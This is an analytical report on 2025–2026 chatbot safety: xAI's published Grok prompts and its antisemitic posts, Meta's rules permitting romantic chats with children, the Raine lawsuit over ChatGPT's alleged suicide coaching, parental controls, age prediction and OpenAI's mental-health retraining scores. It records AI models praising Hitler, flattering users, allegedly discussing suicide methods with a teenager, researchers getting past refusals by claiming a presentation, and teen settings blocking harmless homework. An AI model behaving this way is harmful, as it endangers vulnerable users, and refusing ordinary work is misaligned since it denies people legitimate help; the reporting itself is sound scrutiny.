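xAI had not previously published the instructions it blamed for the offensive posts. Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, found that the line about offending people appeared nowhere in the history of xAI's published prompts. Lawler (2025), in *xAI explains the Grok Nazi meltdown*, noted that the blamed lines were separate from those xAI had added a day earlier, and that neither set matched the prompts for the new Grok 4.

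xAI may have written and discarded the old lines before it began publishing in May, in which case their absence from the history broke no promise. But from the night of 7 July they were part of the live prompt and the public version was wrong. Anyone who checked GitHub during those 16 hours would have found a prompt that lacked the very instructions xAI later blamed.

Some people were checking the published prompts. On the morning of 8 July, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) quoted Lucas Hansen, a co-founder of the nonprofit CivAI, who traced Grok's more conservative answers to the public edit. By then the hidden instructions had been running for nearly nine hours. Hansen was probably right about the political tilt, but he could not see the second change in the repository.

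It is less clear how much each change contributed to the praise of Hitler. After the posts, xAI deleted the public line about politically incorrect claims, which suggests it considered that line a risk too. Solomon Messing of New York University doubted that the line was the main cause. He argued that a change in training was more likely in Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, published before xAI gave its full explanation. He added that if one prompt was all that kept Grok from Nazi rhetoric, the safeguard was very weak.

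Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, gave the prompt more weight, telling Czopek that a single sentence can fundamentally change how such systems respond. xAI said the fault was independent of the underlying model. The timing supports its account, since the worst posts came within a day of the code update. But the ablations show only which lines set off the behaviour, not why this model responded to a request for engaging, human replies by praising Hitler. Messing's objection about weak training still applies to that question.

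The other two May measures also did poorly. xAI had promised to review changes to prompts, but the July fault came from a code update that altered the prompt as a side effect, so a check on prompt edits alone would have missed it. xAI did not say in its explanation whether anyone had reviewed the code. On 21 July, the senators and representatives asked what checks the company had introduced since May and requested written answers by 11 August.

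xAI reported that it noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July and began investigating at once. Even if staff noticed them just before noon Pacific time, the account stayed online for about three more hours. The bad replies in May had lasted only a few hours in total, so the July incident was no shorter, even if xAI had a round-the-clock monitoring team by then.

xAI apologised and made new promises. It had removed the old code and "refactored the entire system", meaning that it had restructured the software, and it would publish the new prompt. It had also said on 8 July that it was acting to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". A filter of this kind addresses the harm more directly than publication does, because it can stop an offensive reply whatever the cause. Outsiders cannot inspect it, however, and xAI gave no figures for how much it catches.

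### What publication achieved

Publishing the system prompts helped outsiders diagnose Grok's political slant. The best example is a New York Times experiment, described in The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. Reporters put 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, to Grok through its API. They repeated the questions with xAI's system prompts from different times so they could compare each version's effect.

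By 11 July, the changes had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to choose under the 16 May prompt but named the left under the 6 July prompt. Its answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left. A business version of Grok that lacked these editorial instructions gave much more neutral answers, which is further evidence that the slant came largely from the prompt.

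The experiment required dated copies of the prompts, which xAI's repository provides. The experiment's results apply to political opinions under controlled conditions. They do not establish what caused the antisemitic posts, which depended on both the live threads and the hidden instructions.

Publishing the prompts also worked as xAI had intended in a second case. Soon after xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, users noticed that it searched for Musk's views before answering controversial questions. Its official prompt contained no such instruction, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*. Willison thought the most likely explanation was that the model "knows" xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI.

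xAI gave a similar explanation on 15 July. It also described a second fault: when users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web and found a viral meme about "MechaHitler". The company changed the prompt and published the edit. Willison (2025) picked out the most relevant addition, which required answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis". Readers could see both the problem and the attempted remedy within days. They could also see that xAI was using an instruction to restrain a habit that no earlier instruction had asked for.

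There is much less evidence that publication prevented anything. The Verge reported on the "politically incorrect" edit on 7 July, before the antisemitic posts, but xAI removed the line only after them. xAI had reversed the February edit in response to public attention alone, three months before the repository existed. The difference may be that xAI regarded the February instruction as a mistake, while the July one was company policy. On 15 July, according to The Decoder, xAI brought back an earlier prompt that again allowed politically incorrect answers.

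Publishing the prompts could still deter an employee from adding an embarrassing instruction, and any incidents it prevented would not appear in the record. But it can deter employees only if the repository matches the prompts in use. The events of July showed that it might not, a problem xAI could have mostly fixed by updating the repository automatically, as Willison recommended.

### The repository to the end of 2025

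By November, according to the Future of Life Institute, the repository included the system prompts for Grok 4 on grok.com and X, Grok 3, Grok's X account and Grok Explain, a feature that explains posts. It also included the text xAI places before the instructions of businesses using Grok through the API. It covered more than Anthropic's published prompts, which left out the API.

The institute's list did not mention Grok 4 Heavy, a slower and more thorough version that cost $300 a month. In July, a user reported that Heavy refused to reveal its prompt. Willison first took this for a deliberate restriction, then added that it could be a display fault. He also thought Heavy might have searched for the ordinary Grok 4 prompt when it seemed to show its own. Tesla was adding Grok to its cars around the same time. The list had no separate entry for that assistant either, though the assistant may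 have used one of the published prompts.

xAI updated the files several times in July, when Grok was under close scrutiny, and less often in the autumn. Its GitHub page still gave 2 September as the date of the last change to the prompts after another xAI project had changed on 24 October. That is a gap of more than seven weeks. The company may simply have left its prompts alone during that time, and the dates cannot rule this out. Forty-six issues and 25 pull requests from the public stood open on the same page. xAI had invited feedback on every change, but it had made no commitment to answer it.

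In the first two weeks of November, xAI quietly gave a growing share of users early versions of a new model, Grok 4.1. It compared their answers with the existing model's in blind tests on live traffic, and the new model won 64.78% of the comparisons. Users would have learned little about this change from the prompt repository, even if xAI had kept it up to date, because xAI had replaced the model itself.

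## August to December 2025: first protections for minors at Meta and OpenAI

On 14 August 2025, five weeks after Grok's antisemitic posts, Reuters published its review of the internal rules for Meta's chatbots. Twelve days later, Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI. Both companies responded with protections for teenagers. Some took effect within weeks, while others were unfinished at the end of the year.

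### What Meta's rules allowed

The document Reuters had seen, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", ran to more than 200 pages. It set out what Meta's staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's AI products, including the Meta AI assistant and the chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it, according to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, which carried the Reuters findings.

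The standards allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and to tell children that they were attractive. One sample reply expressed adoration of a shirtless eight-year-old's body. The limit Reuters quoted barred chatbots from describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable, but left open what they could say to users aged 13 to 17.

The document described these answers as acceptable, not necessarily "ideal or even preferable." But contractors who judged responses by these standards would have had no reason to mark down a romantic reply to a child, so the rules could have influenced the models' training.

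Meta removed the passages on romance with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman Andy Stone called the examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and acknowledged that the company had enforced those policies inconsistently. A simple error seems unlikely, since so many departments had approved the document. Stone's statement did not make clear whether the reviewers had overlooked the passages or accepted them.

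Stone said Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters had flagged, and the company declined to share the updated document. Some outside evidence of the new rules came in late September, when Platformer's *ChatGPT adds parental controls* noted a Business Insider report on leaked Meta guidelines, which now required the chatbot to refuse any request for sexual roleplay involving minors.

### Meta's interim rules and the controls it planned

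In late August, a Meta spokesperson said the company was training its AIs not to talk with teenagers about self-harm, suicide, disordered eating or romance, and to guide them to expert resources instead. Teenagers would also have access only to selected AI characters. MediaPost's *Meta Responds To Child Safety Concerns With AI Chatbot Training* reported that these would promote education and creativity. That would exclude sexualised user-made characters such as "Step Mom" and "Russian Girl".

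The changes were to reach teen accounts in English-speaking countries over the following weeks. The spokesperson said the limit on characters applied "for now", and MediaPost concluded that the new protections were temporary.

Besides romantic roleplay, Meta had to address a Washington Post report that its chatbots had coached teen accounts on suicide, and that one had planned a joint suicide and raised it again in later conversations. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children's use of technology, found that Meta AI's safeguards failed in every app and type of conversation it examined, and rated the companion-style versions unsafe for anyone under 18.

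In mid-October, Meta added a general standard for what its AIs could say to teenagers, modelled on film ratings for ages 13 and over. Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, explained in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (2025) that responses should not feel out of place in a film suitable for that age. The comparison is easy for parents to understand but hard to test, because a film does not answer questions about a viewer's own life. In April 2026, after an agreement with the Motion Picture Association, Meta added a note that the association had neither rated nor endorsed its settings.

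Mosseri and Wang also described the rule on self-harm more loosely than the August spokesperson had. They said AI characters would avoid "age-inappropriate" discussions of self-harm, suicide and disordered eating, as well as any conversation that encouraged them. The new wording allows supportive conversations that a complete ban would cut short. It also gives Meta more room to decide what counts as a violation.

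Their main announcement, on 17 October, concerned parents, who would be able to:

- turn off their teenager's one-to-one chats with all AI characters;
- block particular characters;
- see the topics their teenager discussed with AI characters and with the Meta AI assistant.

Parents could not turn off Meta's assistant, because the company wanted teenagers to keep access to information and educational help, with age-appropriate protections on by default. Ortutay (2025) reported in *With half of teens regularly turning to AI companions* that parents would also be unable to read full conversations. The exception matters because the standards Reuters reviewed had applied to the assistant too, and Common Sense Media's findings were not limited to AI characters. A parent worried about conversations on self-harm would be able to block AI characters but not the assistant, where those conversations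 could also happen.

Meta planned to release these controls in early 2026, starting with Instagram. Until then, parents could see whether their teenager was chatting with AI characters and limit total daily time in the app to as little as 15 minutes. Josh Golin, head of the children's advocacy group Fairplay, told Ortutay that Meta's October announcements were meant to forestall legislation and reassure parents. In January 2026, with the controls still unreleased, Meta announced that in the coming weeks it would temporarily remove teenagers' access to all AI characters.

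### The Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mostly for schoolwork. By late autumn he was telling it about his anxiety and thoughts of suicide. He died on 11 April 2025.

Adam Raine's parents, Matthew and Maria, allege that ChatGPT presented itself as the only confidant who understood him. The *First Amended Complaint*, written by their law firm, Edelson PC, alleges that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with him from January 2025 and continued after he showed it evidence of earlier attempts. It also alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from leaving a sign that could have led his family to intervene, and offered to draft a suicide note.

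OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 of Adam's mentions of suicide, according to the original complaint as reported in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. If that is right, the system detected the danger many times, but OpenAI had no procedure for getting him help from a person when it did.

Adam died two weeks before the flattering GPT-4o update reached all users, so OpenAI's withdrawal of that update could not have helped him. His family blames GPT-4o's original design, including its memory, humanlike manner and tendency to flatter. They also allege that OpenAI moved up the 2024 launch to compete with Google, which made proper safety testing impossible. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), they asked the court to require age verification, parental consent and controls for minors, and an automatic end to conversations about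 suicide or self-harm methods.

On the day the family sued, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). The company said its safeguards worked more reliably in "common, short exchanges" than in long ones, where parts of the model's safety training may degrade. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a helpline when someone first mentions suicide but, after many messages, give an answer that its training should have prevented. OpenAI also said its classifiers, the programs that decide whether to block a response, sometimes underestimated the severity of the content.

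Short conversations were not reliably safe either. Earlier that August, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate had posed as vulnerable teenagers and classified more than half of ChatGPT's 1,200 responses as dangerous, according to PBS News. ChatGPT usually gave a warning before the harmful advice. Education Week (2025) reported that the researchers easily got past refusals by saying the information was for a presentation. In one case, harmful advice appeared within two minutes. OpenAI replied that it was developing better tools to detect distress and would keep improving the model's behaviour.

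### The allegation that OpenAI loosened its rules

On 22 October, the family amended their complaint to allege that OpenAI had weakened its self-harm rules twice before Adam's death. They cite three versions of its public guidelines. They say the earliest told ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, five days before GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI told ChatGPT to give users space "to feel heard and understood" and not to change the subject or leave the conversation. It also prohibited ChatGPT from encouraging or enabling self-harm. The family says that in February 2025, OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care in risky situations and try to prevent imminent harm.

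The family's lawyers published usage figures in a summary of the amended complaint, *News Alert* (2025). Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January, 1.6% of which contained self-harm language, to 300 a day in April, 17% of which did, or about 50 a day. The lawyers attribute the rise to the February change. The timing is consistent with that, but Adam's crisis could also have worsened for reasons unrelated to the guidelines.

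According to Ostrovsky (2025), the amendment changed the family's legal argument from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could increase the damages. eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen’s Death* reported that OpenAI declined to discuss the specifics and said it continuously refined its systems to better protect users.

OpenAI gave a different history of the early rules in its August post, writing that since early 2023 it had trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions, respond with empathy and steer people towards help. If so, the May 2024 change may have put existing practice into writing. Staying in the conversation is also not necessarily less safe than refusing, since a person in crisis may leave if the chatbot refuses. The February change is harder to defend because the family says it removed an explicit prohibition. Even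 so, discussing methods with a suicidal teenager would seem to violate an instruction to prevent imminent harm. The lawyers answer that "imminent" covered only the immediate moment, not the months in which Adam talked about suicide.

OpenAI filed its response to the lawsuit on 25 November. It said ChatGPT had directed Adam to help more than 100 times, and it cited messages in which he said he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). It also argued that his "misuse" of ChatGPT had contributed to the harm, since its terms of use prohibited asking for advice about self-harm. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre reported that OpenAI cited a clause telling users not to rely on the chatbot's output as their only source of truth.

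The Decoder reported that OpenAI accused the family of quoting selected excerpts and gave the court the full transcripts under seal. The public therefore cannot check either account. Both could be partly accurate, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline 100 times and still give dangerous answers in between. OpenAI had described that kind of failure in August.

### OpenAI's 120-day plan and the safety router

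On 2 September, OpenAI previewed its plans for the next 120 days, to 31 December. The plans covered help for more kinds of crisis, easier access to emergency services and experts, connections to trusted contacts, and protections for teenagers. OpenAI promised only "a focused effort" to launch as many improvements as possible that year, but it promised parental controls within a month.

OpenAI was still exploring other ideas it had raised in August, including a network of licensed therapists whom people could reach through ChatGPT and an option for the chatbot to contact a chosen person in severe cases. The company took advice from a council of well-being experts and from more than 90 physicians who had already contributed to its work on mental health, but said it remained responsible for its decisions.

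The plan also included the safety router, which was to send conversations showing acute distress to a reasoning model. The router extended software that already chose between fast chat models and reasoning models. OpenAI had trained its reasoning models with deliberative alignment, a method that teaches a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. In the company's tests, these models applied the rules more consistently and were harder to manipulate.

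Routing addresses one of the weaknesses OpenAI had acknowledged, because a different model replies in place of one whose safeguards may have weakened over a long conversation. But the router still has to detect distress. If it underestimates how serious a message is, as OpenAI's blocking software sometimes did, the original model will answer. Routing also changes only what ChatGPT writes. It does not tell anyone else that the user is in danger, which OpenAI's alerts to parents were meant to do.

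### Linked accounts and alerts to parents

OpenAI launched its parental controls for all ChatGPT users on 29 September, within the month it had promised. Either a parent or a teenager can send the invitation, and the controls take effect once the other accepts. According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), linking the accounts automatically reduces graphic content, viral challenges, extreme beauty ideals, and sexual, romantic or violent roleplay. Only the parent can turn these protections off.

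Parents can also set quiet hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and disable voice mode, memory or image generation. OpenAI had also promised to let parents turn off chat history, but did not mention this option at launch. OpenAI may use a teenager's conversations to improve its models unless a parent changes the default setting, according to its *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*.

OpenAI's software looks for signs that a teenager may be thinking about self-harm, and a small team of trained staff reviews the cases it flags. If they see acute distress, OpenAI alerts the parent by email, text message and phone notification, unless the parent has opted out. The company accepted that some alerts would be false alarms and considered that better than staying silent.

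Parents do not see what their child wrote. Platformer explained why with the example of a queer teenager whose distress comes partly from an unsupportive family. Sharing the teenager's exact words could make matters worse. Parents can ask OpenAI for more information, such as when the conversations took place. Lauren Jonas, the company's head of youth well-being, told Platformer that OpenAI wanted to give parents enough information to act while preserving some privacy.

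OpenAI quickly changed its position on contacting the authorities. On 26 August, it said it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. Three weeks later, Altman (2025) wrote in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* that if a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts, the company would try to reach the parents and, if it could not, would contact the authorities in cases of imminent harm. When the alerts launched at the end of September, OpenAI was still working out the procedure for contacting the authorities.

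OpenAI's parental controls depend on the teenager's consent. Either the parent or the teenager can unlink their accounts at any time, although OpenAI notifies the parent if the teenager does. The controls cover only the linked account, so a teenager can avoid them by opening another. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* predicted that it would be difficult to persuade teenagers to link their accounts. Platformer called the alerts a feature that could save lives, but objected that parental controls shift some responsibility for ChatGPT's safety onto parents, who must also create their own accounts.

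In Adam's case, an alert might have reached his parents if their accounts had been linked to his and the reviewers had acted on the flags. Without a link, OpenAI's software could have recognised the same danger but would have had no parent to notify.

### Age prediction and its errors

OpenAI planned to use age prediction for teenagers without a linked parent. In *Building towards age prediction* (2025), published on 16 September, the company said ChatGPT would automatically apply the teen settings to users it identified as minors. If the system was unsure or lacked information, it would treat the user as a minor, and adults could then prove their age. Altman wrote that OpenAI might also ask for identity documents in some cases or countries. He acknowledged that this compromised adults' privacy but called it "a worthy tradeoff".

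The teen settings restricted more than sexual content. Altman wrote that ChatGPT would not flirt with users under 18 or discuss suicide with them, even for creative writing, although it should help an adult write a story that depicts a suicide. This rule prevents teenagers from using a story or school project as an excuse, but it also means ChatGPT will refuse some who really are writing one.

OpenAI announced the rollout of age prediction on 20 January 2026, after the 120 days had ended, although it had reported early stages of the work in December. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals used: how long the account has existed, the times of day the user is active, patterns of use and the user's stated age. A help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics a user discusses.

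OpenAI's prediction of a user's age can change, so an adult may lose access to some features after years of normal use. They can verify their age by taking a live selfie or uploading an identity document to Persona, an outside verification company, which deletes the material within seven days. Once Persona has confirmed the user's age, OpenAI stops predicting it.

Any such system has to balance missing minors against wrongly restricting adults. Suppose a chatbot has 100,000 accounts belonging to minors and 900,000 belonging to adults. If the company restricts only accounts that probably belong to minors, it might miss 20,000 minors and wrongly restrict 45,000 adults. If it also restricts accounts it is unsure about, it might miss only 5,000 minors but wrongly restrict 180,000 adults. These figures are invented, not estimates of OpenAI's accuracy.

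| Rule (invented figures) | Minors missed | Adults wrongly restricted | Adults' share of restricted accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: restrict probable minors | 20,000 | 45,000 | 36% |
| Cautious: also restrict when unsure | 5,000 | 180,000 | 65% |

The cautious rule protects 15,000 more minors and restricts 135,000 more adults, or nine more adults for each additional minor. If minors held only 5% of the accounts and the error rates stayed the same, it would restrict 19 more adults for each additional minor. The right rule therefore depends on the share of accounts held by minors as well as on how seriously the company takes each kind of error.

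Age checks reduce the number of adults who stay wrongly restricted. If two thirds of the adults wrongly restricted under the cautious rule verified their age, 60,000 would remain restricted, but 120,000 would have had to give a selfie or an identity document to another company. Verification does little for the 5,000 missed minors, who already have adult access and no reason to correct the mistake.

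OpenAI's stated default matches the cautious rule, but its September and January posts don't give error rates or say how certain it must be before treating someone as an adult. Tech Policy Press asked what accuracy would be good enough when the system can mistake a 13-year-old for an adult. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to relax the threshold over time, because adults who lose features can complain or leave, while a minor mistaken for an adult looks like any other satisfied customer.

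### Early outside tests

Meta did not release its new parental controls in 2025, so outsiders could not test them. OpenAI's were available from the end of September, and Common Sense Media published an assessment on 23 October. The group had advised OpenAI on the controls, and its head of AI programmes, Robbie Torney, had called them "a good starting point" in OpenAI's announcement.

The assessment rated ChatGPT "High Risk" for teenagers, despite what Torney called meaningful progress. Common Sense Media (2025) found that alerts about suicide or self-harm often took more than 24 hours to arrive. ChatGPT did well in short exchanges but struggled to keep to its limits in long ones, especially when a teenager built an elaborate scenario. OpenAI had acknowledged the problem with long conversations two months earlier and had since introduced routing, but the problem persisted, so the fix was at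 best incomplete.

A further test in November gave similar results. According to Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*, Common Sense Media sent messages that explicitly mentioned suicide and self-harm. Alerts took from 24 to more than 48 hours to arrive, and some never came. Human review, which reduces false alarms but takes time, may explain part of the delay. OpenAI built the system for acute emergencies, in which a warning that arrives a day late is of little use.

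In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System*, Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues (2026) at the University of Texas at Austin tested the system with a simulated child's account linked to a parent's email inbox. Alerts typically arrived soon after the session, though the timing varied from day to day. Conversations about physical harm triggered alerts most often, and those about pornography and health did so occasionally, while privacy violations, fraud, hate speech and malware triggered none.

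The missing alerts did not break OpenAI's promise, because the company had offered to notify parents about acute distress, not every kind of risk. But they do show that parents can infer very little from receiving no alert. Lyonne Zhu of the Family Online Safety Institute also tested a simulated teen account and, in *Testing OpenAI Parental Controls Parental Controls*, raised concerns about age checks, delayed enforcement, exposure to risky content and purchases made within a chat.

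OpenAI had conceded at launch that its guardrails were "not foolproof" and that a determined user could get around them. When Engadget later asked which conversations about eating disorders would trigger an alert, the company said only that any sign of possible "serious self-harm" could trigger one. Without a more precise rule, outside testers cannot always tell whether a missing alert is a malfunction or a decision by the reviewers.

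Ersoz and colleagues found that the current version of ChatGPT gave fewer inappropriate answers than the older models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. It still produced some unsuitable health advice and mildly sexual content. The stricter settings also blocked harmless schoolwork, including anatomy homework, historical analysis that quoted slurs, and questions about how to avoid being hacked. The system did not report these refusals to the parent, who could have adjusted the settings.

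## October 2025 onward: retraining ChatGPT for mental-health crises

Parental controls and age prediction do not help adults in distress. OpenAI's main measure for them was to retrain the model. On 3 October 2025 it deployed a new version of GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model, and its safety router began sending the conversations it picked out to that model. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published on 27 October, explains the company's methods and results and estimates how many users show signs of crisis.

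### The written guides and the clinicians

OpenAI described a five-step process. The company maps the kinds of harm a conversation could cause, then measures them using tests, real conversations and user research. Outside mental-health experts review its definitions and policies. OpenAI then retrains the model and changes the product, measures again, and corrects what has not worked.

The definitions are detailed guides, which OpenAI calls taxonomies. Each one describes the features of a type of sensitive conversation and what good and bad replies look like. OpenAI uses the same guides to train the model and to score it. This keeps training and testing consistent, but if a guide is wrong, the model learns the wrong reply and the test scores that reply as correct.

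OpenAI wrote guides for three areas. The first covers psychosis and mania, including weaker signs such as an isolated delusion. OpenAI started with these conditions because they are fairly common emergencies with intense symptoms, and because its existing work on suicide already covered the most acute form of depression. The guide on suicide and self-harm includes indirect signs that mean little alone but are significant together. The guide on emotional reliance distinguishes healthy use from an exclusive attachment to the chatbot that interferes with a person's relationships, well-being or obligations.

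In one of OpenAI's examples, a user believes that aircraft are targeting them and stealing their thoughts. The retrained model's reply takes the fear seriously but states plainly that no aircraft or outside force can steal or insert thoughts. It suggests breathing and grounding exercises, then contacting a doctor, a friend or a crisis line. By contrast, the April version of GPT-4o told a user who had stopped taking medication that it was proud of them.

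More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors contributed to the retraining, out of a network of nearly 300 clinicians who have practised in 60 countries. Each did at least one of four things: write ideal replies, analyse the model's replies, rate their safety, or give general advice. The total therefore doesn't measure how many clinicians judged the result. OpenAI did not say whether any of those who wrote the ideal replies later rated the model.

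### Three measures of the improvement

OpenAI tested the new version in three ways. A grading model scored its replies in more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area. The compliance rate rose from 27% to 92% for psychosis and mania, from 77% to 91% for suicide and self-harm, and from 50% to 97% for emotional reliance. Clinicians rated replies from the new model and from GPT-4o. OpenAI also estimated how often ChatGPT's replies to real users fell short. It reported the last two results only as reductions, so the table shows the compliance rates as failure rates to make the three comparable.

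| Area | Automated test: failures in August and October versions | Clinicians: fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o (sample) | Live traffic: estimated fall in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 73% to 8%, a cut of 89% | 39% (677) | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 23% to 9%, a cut of 61% | 52% (630) | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% to 3%, a cut of 94% | 42% (507) | About 80% |

The new model did better in all nine comparisons, but the improvement was much smaller in the clinicians' ratings than in the grading model's. The different baselines may partly explain this. The automated test compared the October version with the 15 August version of GPT-5, whereas the clinicians' figures compare it with GPT-4o, a model from an earlier generation. The clinicians' figures therefore cannot separate the effect of the October retraining from the other differences between GPT-4o and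 GPT-5.

The graders also seem to have applied different standards. Clinicians judged whether a reply was desirable. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports automated scores for psychosis and emotional reliance, which measure only whether a reply avoids content that OpenAI's policy disallows. A clumsy or cold reply can pass that test and still seem poor to a psychiatrist.

OpenAI also built its automated tests around conversations that its existing models handled badly, which puts the older model at a disadvantage. Suppose two models each fail in 100 of 1,000 conversations, but mostly in different ones. If the company tests both on the 100 that the old model got wrong, the old model will score close to zero. The new one might fail only ten of them and score 90%, although it is no safer overall.

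Live traffic is less prone to this distortion because its conversations were not selected for the old model's failures. The estimated reductions of 65% to 80% are better evidence of a real gain than the jump from 27% to 92%, but they depend on software that can find rare conversations among a vast number of ordinary ones. For suicide and self-harm, OpenAI attributed the reduction to "additional safeguards" as well as the new model, so that figure does not measure the effect of retraining alone.

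OpenAI also evaluated its latest models in long conversations, where it had admitted in August that ChatGPT was weak. It assembled long conversations that were especially likely to go wrong and estimated that the models stayed over 95% reliable in them.

### Disagreement among clinicians, and what got worse

Clinicians who rated the same reply agreed on whether it was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. How far that exceeds chance depends on what share of the replies were undesirable, which OpenAI did not disclose. If half were undesirable, two raters guessing at random in that proportion would agree 50% of the time, well below 71%. If one in five were undesirable, they would agree 68% of the time, only slightly below 71%.

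Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* took the disagreement as a sign that nobody has settled what counts as a good reply to a person in crisis. A compliance rate of 97% therefore means that the model nearly always follows OpenAI's guide, but a given psychiatrist might be satisfied with a smaller share of its replies.

Training a model for one kind of conversation can make it worse at others, and the addendum includes results that help check for this. The October version scored better in 12 of the 13 categories of disallowed content OpenAI listed, but its score for extremism fell from 93.3% to 92.5%. On SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions, its rate of false answers rose from 49% to 52%. These losses were small compared with the gains in the areas OpenAI had targeted. On the addendum's two self-harm tests, failures fell by 47% for user intent and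 44% for instructions, a smaller improvement than on the headline test.

### The scores of later models

OpenAI promised in October to add emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies other than suicide to the standard tests it runs on new models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), published on 12 November, included scores for both, which had fallen.

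GPT-5.1 Instant scored 88.3% on mental health, down from 94.4% for the October version, which means its failure rate about doubled. Its score on emotional reliance fell from 98.6% to 94.5%, nearly quadrupling the failure rate. It was still far better than the August version. OpenAI called the declines slight regressions. Early trials on live users suggested a small improvement on mental health and a decline on emotional reliance, but statistical confidence in both results was low. OpenAI released the model and said it would investigate further.

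OpenAI also rescored the older models for this release, and the results showed that the measurements were unstable. The August model's score on emotional reliance rose from 50.7% in the October document to 68.8% in November. The retraining cut failures by about 95% on either set of figures. But the gain on the test of self-harm intent disappeared, with the August and October versions both scoring 89.3%.

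The same figures are relevant to OpenAI's decision in October to route distressed users to GPT-5 Instant instead of a reasoning model. GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning model of that generation, scored 46.6% on mental health, less than half the retrained Instant model's score, and was also weaker on emotional reliance. But it did better on both self-harm tests, scoring 95.9% on intent against Instant's 89.3%, and 97.9% on instructions against 94.3%. The switch probably helped users with delusions but may have led to worse responses for suicidal users.

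In December, OpenAI reported higher scores for GPT-5.2 in all three areas, according to Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release*. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (27 February 2026), the company changed the test, announcing evaluations that simulate long conversations about mental health.

In the older tests, OpenAI used a fixed dialogue and graded only the model's last reply. In the new ones, software plays a difficult user and adapts to the model's replies, and OpenAI grades each one. The new format is closer to how conversations go wrong in practice, but its scores can't be compared with those from October 2025. The table shows the results for ChatGPT's everyday models from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) and its successor, *GPT-5.6* (August 2026).

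| Model | Scored in | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | May 2026 | 81.8% | 97.6% | 84.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | May 2026 | 100% | 99.2% | 97.6% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | May 2026 | 100% | 99.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | May 2026 | 99.9% | 96.3% | 91.3% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | August 2026 | 98.4% | 98.7% | 81.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | August 2026 | 99.6% | 96.5% | 83.9% |
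| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | August 2026 | 99.1% | 98.9% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | August 2026 | 98.1% | 96.1% | 90.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | August 2026 | 97.7% | 96.5% | 91.1% |

The progress on mental health has lasted, and these models have rarely failed the mental-health test from GPT-5.2 on. Results on self-harm have worsened, with failures rising from 2.4% of replies with GPT-5.2 Instant to 7.6% with GPT-5.3 and 8.7% with GPT-5.5. OpenAI reasonably found GPT-5.5 Instant largely comparable to GPT-5.3, but comparing each model only with the one before it makes a gradual decline easy to miss.

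The decline began with GPT-5.3 Instant, which OpenAI had built to give fewer caveats and "dead ends", according to its *GPT‑5.3 Instant System Card* (2026). OpenAI did not connect the decline to this design change, and the scores cannot show whether they are related.

An update in June cut the self-harm failure rate to 3.3%. In August, GPT-5.6 Sol replaced that version for paying users and failed three times as often, at 9.9%. OpenAI acknowledged that the increase was statistically significant. According to OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, free users got GPT-5.6 Luna. Luna scored about the same as Sol. These rates are per reply, so the share of conversations with at least one bad reply could be much higher. If a conversation had ten replies and failures were independent, about 29% of conversations would include a failure at the June rate and 65% at Sol's. Failures probably cluster,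 which would lower both shares.

OpenAI's reasoning models also regressed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 98.5% on mental health and 97.7% on self-harm, while GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released by late April, scored 82% and 86.8%. GPT-5.5 therefore failed on mental health twelve times as often as its predecessor. The July version of GPT-5.6 Sol recovered fully on mental health but scored even lower on self-harm, at 85.6%.

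### How much the test scores matter in real use

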